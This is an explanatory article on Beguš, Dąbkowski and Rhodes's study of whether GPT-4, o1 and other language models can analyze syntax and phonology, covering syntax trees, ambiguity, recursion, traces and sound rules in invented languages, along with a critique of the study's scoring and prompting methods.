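# "Large Linguistic Models": Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes on whether GPT-4 and o1 can analyze language

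## What question does the paper ask, and what must a reader know to follow its tests?

*Large Linguistic Models* (2025), by Gašper Beguš, Maksymilian Dąbkowski and Ryan Rhodes, tests whether large language models, which can use language, can also analyze it. These models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. All three authors are linguists. Beguš works at the University of California, Berkeley, where Dąbkowski recently completed his doctorate, and Rhodes works at Rutgers University. The paper began in 2023 as a set of example conversations with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and by 2025 had become a graded experiment on four models.

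Using a language and analyzing it are separate skills. English speakers end "dogs" with a "z" sound and "cats" with an "s" sound, but few of them could explain why. Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes use the term "metalinguistic ability" for the ability to analyze language explicitly, as linguists do. In Quanta Magazine's *In a First, AI Models Analyze Language As Well As a Human*, an article about the study, Beguš describes it as "the ability not just to use a language but to think about language".

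Most earlier tests of models' grammar measured how well they use language. A researcher might show a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether it gives "are" a higher probability than "is" as the next word, or give it a good and a bad version of one sentence and see which it prefers. Piantadosi (2024) reports in *Modern language models refute Chomsky’s approach to language* that in 2019, neural networks of an older type got roughly three quarters of a collection of more than ten thousand published acceptability judgments right, against human reliability in the upper 80s to 90 percent. A variant of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, later reached nearly 90 percent on a standard battery of constructions. A model can pass all these tests without producing any analysis. Beguš and colleagues instead ask models to draw the structure of a sentence, say whether it has two meanings, and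 write the rule behind a set of sounds.

Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes regard analyzing language as harder than using it. Children talk fluently years before they can comment on how a sentence is structured (the authors cite developmental psychology research from the 1980s), and an adult who never studies linguistics may never learn to draw a syntax tree. Analyzing language also requires being able to use it, since nobody can explain why a sentence has two meanings without understanding both. A language model learns mostly from text in which people use language rather than analyze it, along with some linguistics textbooks and papers.

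Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes call their method behavioral interpretability. Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network has learned, often by recording the numbers inside the network while it reads a sentence and looking for patterns that match the sentence's grammar. In behavioral interpretability, the researcher instead prompts the model for an explicit analysis and infers from the answer what the model can represent. The method therefore works on commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. However, a correct analysis shows only that the model can produce one, not that it relies on such an analysis when it writes ordinary prose. The two abilities can be separate in people too, since someone who fails a syntax exam can still speak grammatically.

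### The dispute of 2023

The first draft appeared during a dispute over what language models had to do with linguistics. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, published in the New York Times on March 8, 2023, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) argued that such programs describe and predict but do not explain. Noam Chomsky founded generative linguistics, the school which holds that children are born with much of the framework of grammar. The three wrote that the programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax" and so may well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John refuses to talk to people, when it means that he is too stubborn for others to talk to. Steven Piantadosi, a Berkeley psychologist, argued the opposite in the manuscript of his chapter, claiming that language models are themselves genuine theories of language and that their success undermines the case for innate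 grammar. In the published chapter he added that current models get the "stubborn" sentence right. Roni Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University, replied to Piantadosi on March 17. In *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition*, Katzir (2023) showed ChatGPT preferring an ungrammatical sentence to a grammatical one where, he says, every English-speaking child knows better. His main argument is that children reach the right generalizations from a modest amount of speech and the models do not, so the two must learn in different ways, even if a bigger model eventually got the sentence right. More recently, Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, rejected both the dismissal of the models and the dismissal of linguistic structure.

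A test of explicit analysis is directly relevant to the claim in the New York Times, which was about explaining syntax. It is much less relevant to the argument between Piantadosi and Katzir, because a model could write flawless analyses and still have learned language in a completely different way from humans, and from far more text. Beguš and colleagues say they take no side between linguistic theories. The notation they ask for comes largely from Chomsky's tradition, but tree diagrams can be used to test a model whether or not they accurately describe the mind.

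### Trees and X-bar theory

A syntactic tree is a diagram showing how the words of a sentence group into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases. In "Rowan fed the chicken", the words "the chicken" form a unit: "it" can replace them, and they can stand alone as the answer to a question. Together with "fed" they form a larger unit, and "Rowan" completes the sentence. Linguists usually draw this as an upside-down tree with the words at the tips, but the same information fits on one line:

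`[Rowan [fed [the chicken]]]`

A program that produces only text can draw a tree by writing code for it. In the 2023 conversations, the authors asked GPT-4 for code in LaTeX, a typesetting system, using an add-on that turns nested brackets into a diagram.

X-bar theory is a standard scheme for such trees, in which every phrase has the same layers around a head word. Chomsky proposed it in 1970 and Ray Jackendoff worked it out in a 1977 book. Call the head's category X, where X may be a noun (N), a verb (V), a preposition (P) and so on. The head first joins with its complement, the phrase it calls for, and the two make an intermediate layer written X′ and pronounced "X-bar". The X′ then joins with a specifier to make the full phrase, XP. Optional modifiers, or adjuncts, attach to an X′ and give another X′, so they can pile up. In the classic version of the theory, "the student of physics"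 comes out like this, with "student" as the head, "of physics" as its complement and "the" as the specifier:

`[NP the [N′ [N student] [PP of physics]]]`

Whole sentences are built the same way. The head of a sentence is an abstract element that carries tense, called T, or I in older books. A clause that opens with "that" is a CP, a phrase headed by the complementizer "that". These details make the test demanding, because someone who sees roughly which words belong together can still attach a phrase at the wrong layer, and a grader can mark the error.

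### Structural ambiguity

Some strings of words have two meanings because they can group into phrases in two ways. Linguists call this structural ambiguity. One of the test sentences, "Rowan fed his pet chicken", is an example:

`Rowan [fed [his pet chicken]]`

`Rowan [fed [his pet] [chicken]]`

With the first grouping, Rowan keeps a chicken and feeds it. With the second, he feeds chicken to some other animal. The words have their usual meanings in both readings, unlike "bank", which is ambiguous on its own. In other sentences, regrouping also changes a word's grammatical role. Jason Pohl's account of the study for UC Berkeley gives the example "Eliza wanted her cast out". If "her cast" is a phrase, Eliza has a broken arm and wants the plaster off. If "cast out" belongs together, she wants a woman expelled.

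People rarely notice such ambiguities because common sense rules out the odd reading. Tom McCoy, a computational linguist at Yale who was not involved in the study, told Quanta Magazine that ambiguity is notoriously hard for computational models to capture because they lack that common sense. Asking for both trees also tests whether the model can consider the unlikely reading and give it its own structure.

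### Recursion and center embedding

Recursion means placing a phrase inside another phrase of the same type, a step that speakers can repeat without limit. The sentence "The sky is blue" fits inside "Jane said that the sky is blue", which fits inside "Omar heard that Jane said that the sky is blue". Chomsky and others have called recursion a defining feature of human language because it lets a finite vocabulary and a finite set of rules produce infinitely many sentences. That is one reason the paper tests it separately. Others dispute the claim. Some linguists say that Pirahã, an Amazonian language, lacks recursion, and Piantadosi calls this probably the most striking case of "a universal that wasn't".

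In the examples about the sky, each new layer goes on at the edge of the sentence. Center embedding puts the inner clause in the middle of the outer one. "The cat died" becomes "the cat the dog bit died", where "the dog bit" says which cat. One layer is manageable. Two defeat most people on first hearing, as in a sentence that Katzir uses and that the authors borrowed for GPT-4:

`The mouse [that the cat [that the dog painted] taught] sang`

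The center-embedded sentence means that the dog painted the cat, the cat taught the mouse, and the mouse sang. It breaks no rule of English. Katzir, like generative linguists generally, holds that people know how center embedding works but run out of working memory while applying it, which is why they often succeed when they get more time. Such sentences are so awkward that hardly anyone writes them, which makes them useful to Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes. A model's training text cannot have contained many, so the model has little to copy from.

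### Movement and trace

"Eat" can take an object, and in "She ate the apple" the object comes after the verb. In "What did she eat?" the object is "what", yet it stands at the front. A long-standing analysis holds that "what" starts out after the verb and moves, leaving behind a silent marker called a trace, which linguists write as *t*:

`What did she eat t?`

The trace marks where the moved word is interpreted. In the standard account of questions with more than one clause, the word moves one clause at a time and leaves a trace in each position it moves from. "What did Hans say that he ate?" therefore has one trace after "ate" and another at the front of "that he ate". Newer versions of the theory use silent copies instead of traces, but the two are equivalent for the sentences in these tests.

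The 2023 dispute already centered on gaps of this sort. "John is too stubborn to talk to" has nothing after its last "to", and a reader must infer that the missing person is John. Katzir's test sentences also depended on a gap. In shortened form, "the person that Mary met and that John will talk about" is grammatical, but it becomes ungrammatical if "his new idea" fills the gap after "about". Piantadosi argues that language models handle such questions although nobody built movement into them, and that this counts against the generative account. A student can draw the trace correctly without settling whether anything really moves.

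### Phonological rules and natural classes

Phonology is the study of how a language organizes its sounds. In a phonological rule, one sound (the input) becomes another (the output) in a given context (the environment). Linguists write this as A → B / C _ D, which means "A becomes B between C and D". Either C or D may be empty.

The English plural shows how this works. The ending sounds like "z" in "dogs" and like "s" in "cats". The difference lies in the consonant before it. To make a "g" the speaker's vocal cords vibrate, which makes it a voiced sound; for a "t" they do not, so "t" is voiceless. If "z" is the basic form of the ending, the rule is:

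`z → s / [voiceless] _`

Words like "horse" also add a vowel, which requires a further rule. Voiceless sounds form a natural class, a set of sounds that share a phonetic property and behave alike. Other classes that matter for the tests are stops, such as "p", "t" and "k", which briefly block the air completely; fricatives, such as "f" and "s", which force it through a narrow gap; and obstruents, a larger class that includes both.

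A linguist could instead list the consonants one by one, such as "p", "t", "k" and "f". The list would fit every ordinary English word, but speakers go beyond it. People who pronounce the name "Bach" with its German final consonant, a voiceless sound that most English speakers otherwise never use, give the plural an "s". In 1958, the psychologist Jean Berko showed that children could also form plurals they had never heard. She showed them a picture of an invented creature called a "wug" and asked what two of them would be, and they could supply "wugs". Linguists still call this a wug test, and Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes gave one to GPT-4 with words from a made-up language.

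### From a post to a journal article

The project goes back to the day GPT-4 was released, when Beguš posted on Twitter a syntactic tree that the model had drawn. The drafts give that day as May 14, 2023, but it should be March 14. *OpenAI announces GPT4*, a message to a linguistics mailing list, links to a March 14 New York Times report on the model.

A first draft followed in May 2023, with the subtitle "Analyzing theoretical linguistic abilities of LLMs", and a second in August. These drafts make up the 2023 version, which contains the GPT-4 conversations. In February 2025 the authors posted a rewrite that is in effect a different study, with a graded experiment in place of the conversations. They revised it in May. The journal version came out in December 2025 in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence*, volume 6, number 12, under the subtitle "Investigating LLMs' Metalinguistic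 Abilities".

The 2023 version also had a part on semantics, the study of meaning, but the authors dropped it in the rewrite. In that part, they asked GPT-4 to translate sentences such as "Every student likes a classmate" into lambda calculus, a logical notation that builds a sentence's meaning out of functions.

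## What did GPT-4 get right and wrong in the 2023 version?

For the conversations in the 2023 version, Beguš and colleagues chose the problems by hand, gave them to GPT-4 and judged the replies themselves. When a reply was wrong, they often followed up with a question or a hint. They also tried some of the problems on GPT-3.5, the previous model, for comparison. They reported no scores. The conversations show which problems GPT-4 solved and after what prompting, but not how often it would solve similar ones.

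### Trees for ambiguous and nested sentences

One of the ambiguous sentences, "I saw an elephant with binoculars", is a textbook example. The binoculars belong either to the seeing or to the elephant:

`I [[saw [an elephant]] [with binoculars]]`

`I [saw [an elephant [with binoculars]]]`

Introductions to syntax contain many such sentences with both trees shown, so GPT-4 may have remembered the answer. Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes therefore added "I fed my baby turtles", which they thought the model was less likely to have memorized. It can mean that the speaker fed their young turtles or that the speaker fed turtles to their baby.

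They also used the center-embedded sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang". General knowledge doesn't help a reader work out who did what here, as it would if the dog had chased the cat and the cat had bitten the mouse, because nobody expects a dog to paint or a cat to teach. Katzir had already granted that GPT-4 seemed to parse center embedding correctly in general, so the new part was asking it for the sentence's structure.

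GPT-4 mostly grouped the words correctly in its trees but got some details wrong. *Large Language Models and (Non-)Linguistic Recursion*, a companion paper by Dąbkowski and Beguš from June 2023, gives an example. In GPT-4's tree for "I saw a big blue majestic beautiful elephant", each adjective correctly modifies everything to its right. But GPT-4 labeled each of the resulting phrases AP, for adjective phrase, where X-bar theory requires N′. Taken literally, that makes "beautiful elephant" a kind of adjective. The wrong label matters little for whether GPT-4 can tell which words belong together, but it is still an error in the analysis.

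To test movement, Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes used a German question. German puts the verb at the end of a subordinate clause, so a tree modeled on English does not fit. GPT-4 supplied the German word order and the trace of the moved word only when they prompted it. The trace is the main thing such an exercise tests, and adding one when prompted is easier than noticing that the sentence needs one.

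### Sound rules in an invented language and in Korean

The best safeguard against memorization was a language the authors made up. They gave GPT-4 its nouns in the singular and the plural. The plural of "rap" is "raφa", the plural of "rat" is "raθa" and the plural of "vik" is "vixa", where φ is an "f" made with both lips, θ is the "th" of "thin" and x is the "ch" of "Bach". The plural ending is -a, and before it the stops p, t and k become fricatives, a change linguists call spirantization.

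GPT-4 first answered that the process was assimilation of place, in which a consonant moves to the part of the mouth that a neighboring sound uses. This was wrong, because speakers make both p and φ with the lips, and both k and x with the back of the tongue. The sounds differ in whether the air stops completely. After a corrective question, GPT-4 identified the right process. It then formed the plurals of new nouns, as the children in Berko's wug test did, and extended the rule to b, d and g, although the data contained no examples of these sounds changing.

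Beguš and colleagues see this as "a considerable ability for abstraction and generalization". GPT-4 cannot have copied the answer, because the language did not exist before. But a rule for voiceless stops alone would fit the nouns equally well, so they did not show that b, d and g must change. A linguist would normally prefer the broader rule because it is simpler, and GPT-4 made the same choice. In a later reply, it more carefully listed the voiced sounds as only "potentially" affected.

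Writing the rule in formal notation took more help. The authors told GPT-4 that its rule contained a mistake and asked it to find and correct it. The new version placed the change before `[#, a]`, which in this notation would be a single sound that is both a word boundary and an "a". They then asked for something simpler and got this:

`[+stop] → [+continuant] / _ [a]`

A continuant is a sound that lets air flow through the mouth, so the rule turns stops into fricatives before "a". It states the pattern reasonably well, but it covers every "a", while the version the authors suggested was limited to the suffix.

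They also asked for an analysis in Optimality Theory, a framework that replaces rules with ranked constraints. The form of a word that best satisfies the highest-ranked constraints wins. GPT-4 proposed that a ban on stops before "a" outranks the requirement to leave consonants unchanged, so "raθa" beats "rata". The authors call this reply remarkable and print it in full. The idea is sound, but GPT-4's table marks both candidates, including the winner, with an exclamation mark, the symbol for a violation that eliminates a candidate.

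GPT-3.5 did far worse on the same nouns. It reported vowel harmony, a pattern in which the vowels of a word have to match, and described the last vowel of "raφa" as a back vowel and the last vowel of "vixa" as a front one, although they are the same vowel.

The Korean problem shows how easily a reader can miss a mistake in such replies. In Korean, "s" sounds roughly like English "sh" before the vowel "i":

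`s → sh / _ i`

In the May draft, Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes called GPT-4's rule for Korean "s" correct. By August they had noticed that it wrongly applied only at the start of a word, though "eumsik" (food) has the "sh" sound in the middle. The August draft includes two further prompts before GPT-4 reached the right rule. The answer first counted as a success was therefore reclassified as an error that GPT-4 corrected after prompting. All three linguists had missed the error, and they had no independent grader. The problem is also weaker evidence than the invented language, because Korean "s" is a common exercise for beginners.

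### Meaning

In the semantics part, GPT-4 did reasonably well with simple sentences such as "Every plant is yellow". "Every student likes a classmate" is harder because it has two readings. Each student may like a different classmate, or all the students may like the same one. GPT-4 initially gave a formula only for the first reading. When the authors asked whether there was another, it explained the second correctly and gave a formula for it.

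The formulas were not as good as the explanations. As with the trees, GPT-4 got the structure roughly right but the formalism partly wrong. The first formula included an unnecessary condition that the classmate be a student. In both, GPT-4 gave "likes" and "classmate" their two arguments at once, although it had defined them as functions that take one argument at a time. It also put parentheses where the notation does not allow them.

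### Recursion, and asking the model to check its own work

Dąbkowski and Beguš examined recursion further in their companion paper. They gave GPT-4 eleven short sentences and asked which were recursive and in what way. Five were not, such as "Martha's dog barked". The other six included "A cat bit Martha's dog's tail", with one possessor inside another, and "Mark said that Jolene said hi", with one clause inside another. GPT-4 classified all eleven correctly. GPT-3.5 missed the recursion in "a big blue elephant" and "incredibly quickly", and its explanation of another sentence relied partly on an adjective from a different sentence.

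Next they asked GPT-4 to add one layer of the same kind to each recursive sentence, and then another. To "A boy who I saw a girl liked yelled my name" it added a dog that followed the girl and then a cat that chased the dog, so the sentence ends in "chased followed liked yelled my name". The result is almost unreadable but grammatical. Dąbkowski and Beguš argue that because such sentences are rare in text, GPT-4 must have learned something about grammar beyond which words tend to occur together. That is plausible, and since GPT-4 nested the clauses in response to an explicit request, it was doing more than imitating ordinary prose.

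GPT-4 sometimes made mistakes when Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes repeated the prompt. Once it expanded "Martha's dog's tail" to "Martha's dog's fluffy tail", adding an adjective instead of a possessor. When they asked whether the response contained any mistakes, GPT-4 replaced the phrase with "Martha's neighbor's dog's tail".

The most striking repair concerned the tree for "A cat bit Martha's neighbor's sister's dog's tail". The possessors should nest on the left:

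`[[[[Martha's neighbor]'s sister]'s dog]'s tail]`

GPT-4 first drew a flat tree with no nesting. Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes asked, "Is the tree you drew correct?" The second tree nested the possessors but turned "dog's tail" into a compound noun, "dog tail". When they repeated the question, GPT-4 drew a third tree with every possessor in its own layer. GPT-3.5, prompted the same way, produced two trees that branched in the wrong direction and then what the researchers call "a baroque confused mess".

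They present these repairs as a challenge to Katzir, who had written that more time and resources don't help ChatGPT because its errors reflect flawed knowledge. But Katzir had illustrated the point with GPT-3.5, and Dąbkowski and Beguš found much the same with that model. They disagree with him about GPT-4, which could improve an answer when asked to look again.

It is less certain whether GPT-4 noticed its own errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) divides self-correction into detecting that an answer is wrong, finding the error, and fixing it. A model may also reach a right answer by solving the problem again, without recognizing any mistake. When Beguš and colleagues told GPT-4 that its rule contained a mistake, they had already detected the error themselves. The question "Is the tree you drew correct?" gives away less, but they asked it knowing that the tree was wrong,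 and they stopped asking when it was right.

A fairer test would ask the same question after correct answers too. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models this way, asking them to review every answer without telling them whether it was right. The models usually improved overall, but they also changed some correct answers to wrong ones. This happened in up to 13 percent of cases on two sets of hard reasoning questions, depending on the model, and in at most about 2 percent on logic problems where a solution is easy to check. Dąbkowski and Beguš do not report what GPT-4 would have done if they had questioned a correct tree.

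The companion paper also tested GPT-4 on recursion outside grammar. GPT-4 wrote a short program to build nested sentences, such as one in which Alice reports what Bob said about Charlie's denial of taking a cake. The program works, but it names Charlie before Bob, unlike in the output GPT-4 predicted. GPT-4 also drew pictures that contain smaller copies of themselves. The authors conclude that GPT-4 may be the first language model with a general ability to handle recursion.

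### The claim that GPT-4 was first

In the August draft, Beguš and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is "the first LLM that can generate coherent metalinguistic analyses". The conversations support the claim that GPT-4 can do this better than the claim that it was the first. A few clear successes are enough to show that a model can do something, and GPT-4's analysis of the invented language is one, even if it needed some prompting. This success also counts against the sweeping claim in the New York Times that such programs cannot explain rules of syntax. To show that GPT-4 was first, Beguš and colleagues would have had to test the other models of the time, but they compared it only with GPT-3.5.

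They acknowledged several of the weaknesses. GPT-4 had probably seen some of the problems in training, and OpenAI might have trained it on sentences whose grammar people had already labeled. The authors asked GPT-4 about this but noted that its answer could not be trusted. They also warned that the same prompt in a new chat could produce a substantially different reply. They speculated that the model might interpret a repeated prompt as a request for something new, though a simpler explanation is that chatbots choose their words partly at random. Either way, a single printed conversation may show the model doing better or worse than it usually does.

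An exam gives a better idea of how reliable GPT-4 was. In *Can Chat GPT solve a Linguistics Exam?*, Ronan and Schneider (2023) gave it a past first-year exam from the Technical University of Dortmund, and two examiners marked its answers by the usual scheme. It scored about 77 percent, slightly above the class average of 72. It got 98 percent in phonetics and phonology, but those questions asked for definitions and transcriptions and did not require it to discover a rule. It failed the syntax part with 55 percent.

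GPT-4 lost some of its syntax marks because of the exam's format. It could not see the printed tree, and when asked to draw one, it replied that it could not draw and described the structure in words. Beguš and colleagues had avoided this problem by asking for LaTeX code. But GPT-4 also failed at grouping words, which it had mostly got right in their conversations. When asked whether each of five strings was a phrase, it accepted all five. It defended one of them, "gave a doughnut" in "Clarice gave a doughnut to Samantha yesterday", by saying that "she" could replace the entire sentence.

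Hints make the success rate even harder to judge. If an expert keeps asking until the answer is right, the expert has contributed to the answer, and the method can't measure how much. It also doesn't show how GPT-4 would do on a new problem with a single attempt and someone else marking the result. When Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes ran that test for the 2025 version, GPT-4 got most of the trees wrong.

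## How did o1 compare with GPT-4 and two other models in the 2025 experiment?

For the 2025 version, Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes gave every model the same test instead of holding conversations. They wrote 90 new English sentences and invented 30 small languages, gave each model one attempt at each item, and had other people mark the answers. o1 did far better than the other models at drawing trees and working out where a sound rule applies, but no better than GPT-4 on several easier questions.

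### The four tasks

The four tasks had 30 items each and were divided into ten subtasks. In the recursion task, a model had to classify a sentence as recursive or not, identify the type of recursion, draw the tree and add another layer. In the movement task, it drew a tree with traces. In the ambiguity task, it classified a sentence as ambiguous or not and drew a tree for each reading. In the phonology task, it received 40 words of an invented language and wrote the rule behind them, and the graders marked the rule's input, output and environment separately.

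The experiment tested four models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were older OpenAI models. Llama 3.1 405B was the largest in a family that Meta released in 2024. The fourth model, o1-preview, was an early version of o1, which writes a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning) before its final answer. Together the models produced 480 outputs. Three paid graduate students in linguistics independently marked each subtask right or wrong, and the majority decided the mark.

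The graders judged only the skill under test. In "When do you think she will arrive?", for example, both "when" and "do" have moved, but the graders checked only "when". A tree marked correct may therefore contain other mistakes.

Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes also adjusted the prompts to avoid failures that had little to do with linguistics. Linguists often draw arrows from a trace to the moved word, but in pilot tests the models rarely did this without breaking the LaTeX code, so the researchers told them to leave the arrows out. In the phonology task, the researchers put a space between the sounds of each word, which had helped in an earlier pilot. Language models process text in chunks that often span several letters, and the spaces make it more likely that each sound gets its own chunk.

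### The scores

A score is the share of the 30 items that a model got right.

| Skill | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a sentence is recursive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Drawing a tree for a recursive sentence | about 0.36 | about 0.36 | about 0.36 | 0.87 |
| Drawing a tree with the right trace | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| Drawing both trees for an ambiguous sentence | at most 0.33 | at most 0.33 | at most 0.33 | 0.63 |
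| Finding a sound rule's input and output | lower | about 0.68 | about 0.68 | about 0.68 |
| Finding a sound rule's environment | under 0.14 | under 0.14 | under 0.14 | 0.63 |

All four models nearly always recognized ambiguous sentences as ambiguous. Their scores for naming the type of recursion and for adding a layer ranged from 0.53 to 1.00. The statistical estimates imply that Llama 3.1 got the perfect score, which was for naming the type. OpenAI's models improved with each generation on both subtasks, but o1 was not significantly better than GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 on either. In *Large language models and linguistic recursion*, a poster about the same experiment, Dąbkowski and Beguš note that all four models performed comparably on many tasks.

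Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes also used Llama 3.1 to address the suspicion that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on sentences with labeled grammar. They consider the suspicion unsupported because GPT-4 did no better overall than Llama, which they describe as open-source. This is weak evidence, because Meta released the model but not the text it was trained on.

### "Eliza wanted her cast out"

All four models said that this sentence was ambiguous. (The authors write "recursive" at this point in the preprint, but they mean "ambiguous".) Only o1 then drew two acceptable trees. Without their labels, they look like this:

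`Eliza [wanted [[her cast] out]]`

`Eliza [wanted [her [cast out]]]`

The first tree shows the reading with the plaster cast, and the second shows the reading in which Eliza wants a woman expelled. In both, o1 treated everything after "wanted" as a small clause, which has a subject and a predicate but no tense. But it labeled "out" an adjective, which is unusual, and left "cast out" as one block instead of showing its parts. Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes still judge the analysis correct overall.

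GPT-3.5 grouped the words roughly according to the two readings but gave the phrases the wrong categories. GPT-4 used labels that do not belong to X-bar theory and left the verb "cast" out of its second tree. Llama labeled "Eliza wanted" as a verb.

In the explanation that came with its tree, GPT-4 gave two readings of the sentence, that Eliza wanted a woman to be cast out and that Eliza wanted to cast her out. Llama gave a similar pair. All of these readings are about expelling someone, and neither model mentioned the plaster cast. Both models correctly answered that the sentence is ambiguous, but they didn't identify the ambiguity.

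### Nested clauses and traces

One of the center-embedded sentences was "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented". o1 drew its structure correctly and, when asked for another layer of recursion, expanded the subject to this:

`the worldview [that the prose [that the philosopher [Nietzsche admired] wrote] expressed]`

The new sentence is very hard to read, but it is grammatical. Nietzsche, who wrote the prose in the original sentence, now admires the philosopher who wrote it, and the prose still expresses the worldview. To produce this sentence, o1 had to give "wrote" a new subject and insert a new clause inside the old one, while keeping each verb matched with its noun.

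In a less demanding extension reported by Quanta Magazine, o1 expanded "The astronomy the ancients we revere studied was not separate from astrology" by adding "who lived in lands we cherish" after "revere". The magazine's brackets place the addition inside "we revere", but it describes the ancients. The addition contains a further clause, "we cherish", which makes the nesting one level deeper, but that clause comes at the end of the added phrase, where nesting is easier than in the middle.

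The movement task covered many constructions, including passives, questions and sentences like "The exam is tough to pass", where the missing object of "pass" is the exam. That gap resembles the one in "John is too stubborn to talk to", the sentence from the New York Times essay. For "When do you think she will arrive?", o1 gave this analysis of "when":

`When do you think [t she will arrive t]`

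The last trace shows that "when" refers to the time of arriving, not the time of thinking. The other trace marks the front of the inner clause, where "when" must stop as it moves, according to the standard account. GPT-3.5 drew a simple diagram with no movement. GPT-4 added a second "think she" at the end of the sentence, under the invented label "LngP", and Llama scrambled the words. All four models had been told to pay attention to movement and mark it with traces, so o1's score of 0.93 shows that it could place traces correctly, but not whether it would have included them without being told to.

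### A language that doubles its fricatives

In one of the invented languages, fricatives double between vowels. Linguists call this gemination. The 40 words included these six, where ʃ is the "sh" of "ship", ʒ is the middle consonant of "measure" and ɣ is the voiced counterpart of x:

`affo, amessi, wiʃʃit, voluʒʒip, abɣa, kurx`

The first four have a double fricative with a vowel on each side. The ɣ of "abɣa" follows a consonant and the x of "kurx" ends the word, so both stay single. The v of "voluʒʒip" is single too, because it begins the word. o1 found the pattern and wrote:

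`[+fricative] → [+long] / V _ V`

V stands for any vowel, so the rule lengthens a fricative between two vowels. Llama recognized the doubling but not where it happens:

`C → CC / _ V`

Llama defined C as a list of the fricatives, although the prompt specified natural classes instead of lists. Its larger mistake was requiring a vowel only after the consonant. The rule therefore wrongly predicts a double ɣ in "abɣa" and a double v at the start of "voluʒʒip".

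GPT-4 named the right class of sounds but made the change depend on stress:

`fricative → geminate / _ V[-stress]`

According to this rule, a fricative doubles before an unstressed vowel. The words carried no stress marks, so GPT-4 had no evidence for the rule. "Abɣa" and "voluʒʒip" are also counterexamples to it, unless the last vowel of "abɣa" and the first vowel of "voluʒʒip" happen to be stressed. The graders marked the environment as incorrect.

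GPT-3.5 proposed seven separate rules and missed the doubling. In one rule, the formula turned θ into "f" at the end of a word, but the explanation below it put the change at the beginning. Another rule, as GPT-3.5 explained it, turned velar fricatives into velar fricatives.

In another language, described by Quanta Magazine, vowels become breathy, with extra air escaping through the vocal cords, after voiced obstruents such as "b" and "z". Dąbkowski and Beguš's poster shows one in which consonants made at the ridge behind the upper teeth move forward to the teeth after front vowels such as "i" and "e". o1 solved both. Most of the rules resemble those of real languages, but the researchers class a few as unnatural, such as the doubling of fricatives and the voicing of obstruents at the end of a word. Many languages, including German, do the opposite and make final obstruents voiceless. o1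 solved some of the unnatural rules, which is hard to explain as guessing from what languages usually do.

### Limits of the measurement

The yes-or-no subtasks reveal very little because every sentence in the recursion task was recursive and every sentence in the ambiguity task was ambiguous. A model that always said yes would have scored full marks. On recursion, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama said yes to all 30 sentences, while o1 wrongly called 3 of them non-recursive and came last. Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes relate o1's result to earlier reports that chain of thought can make models worse at some tasks. But without any non-recursive sentences in the test, it is impossible to tell from the scores whether the other three models recognized recursion or merely said yes. The smaller 2023 test was better in this respect, since five of its eleven sentences were not recursive.

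The scores for a rule's input and output have a related problem, because the prompt listed the "phones of interest", meaning the sounds to watch. For the doubling language, the list included each fricative in its single and double form, which nearly reveals which sounds change and what they become. The authors acknowledge that this may explain why the models often got these parts right. The environment is the better measure because the list doesn't hint at it. o1 got the environment right in 19 of 30 languages, so it wrote a fully correct rule for at most 19.

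Each model answered each of the 30 items only once, so the scores are imprecise. A score of 19 out of 30, for example, is compatible with a true success rate of about 46 to 78 percent (95 percent confidence interval). This uncertainty hardly matters for movement, where the gap between 0.93 and 0.27 is far too large to be due to chance.

For ambiguity, the result depends on how the models are compared. Beguš and colleagues first compared o1's trees with the average of the other three models and found a clear advantage (p = 0.007, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 7 times in 1,000 if there were no real difference). They then compared the models in pairs. Making six comparisons increases the risk of finding a difference by chance, so they used a standard correction that raises the p-values. After the correction, no pair reached the conventional threshold of 0.05.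 The p-value was 0.053 for o1 against GPT-4, 0.069 against Llama and 0.22 against GPT-3.5. The estimated gap was largest for GPT-3.5, but its p-value was highest because that estimate was by far the least certain. o1 was probably better than GPT-4 at these trees, but the evidence is weaker than for the other tree tasks and for the environment of sound rules, where o1 beat each of the other models even after the correction.

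The experiment also has no human scores to compare with the models', since graduate students marked the test but did not take it. A score of 0.63 might be poor for a trained linguist or quite respectable, given the many ways to get a tree wrong. Quanta Magazine nevertheless said in a headline that AI models analyze language "As Well As a Human Expert", and likened o1 to a graduate student in linguistics.

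Other researchers can address some of these problems because Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes have published the sentences, the invented languages and the models' full replies. They can regrade the answers, repeat the prompts or try a newer model. However, the published items may end up in later models' training data, which would make a high score less informative.

### From GPT-4 to o1

In 2023, Beguš and colleagues called GPT-4 the first language model that could produce coherent metalinguistic analyses. In the 2025 version, they write that o1, released a year and a half after GPT-4, "may be the first" with this ability, and that GPT-4 could not carry out such analyses consistently.

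This could happen without GPT-4 having become worse. In the conversations it could correct a wrong answer after a hint, while in the experiment its first answer was final. If a model draws about a third of its trees correctly and each attempt is independent, three attempts will produce at least one correct tree about 70 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a hint can help more than a simple retry, but the calculation shows how the same model could produce both sets of results.

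The standard also changed, from producing some such analyses to producing them consistently in the 2025 claim. Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes set no score at which a model counts as consistent. With a threshold of 0.5, o1 would pass on every subtask, even though it failed on 11 of the 30 ambiguous sentences. With a threshold of 0.8, it would pass on recursion and movement but fail on ambiguity and sound rules.

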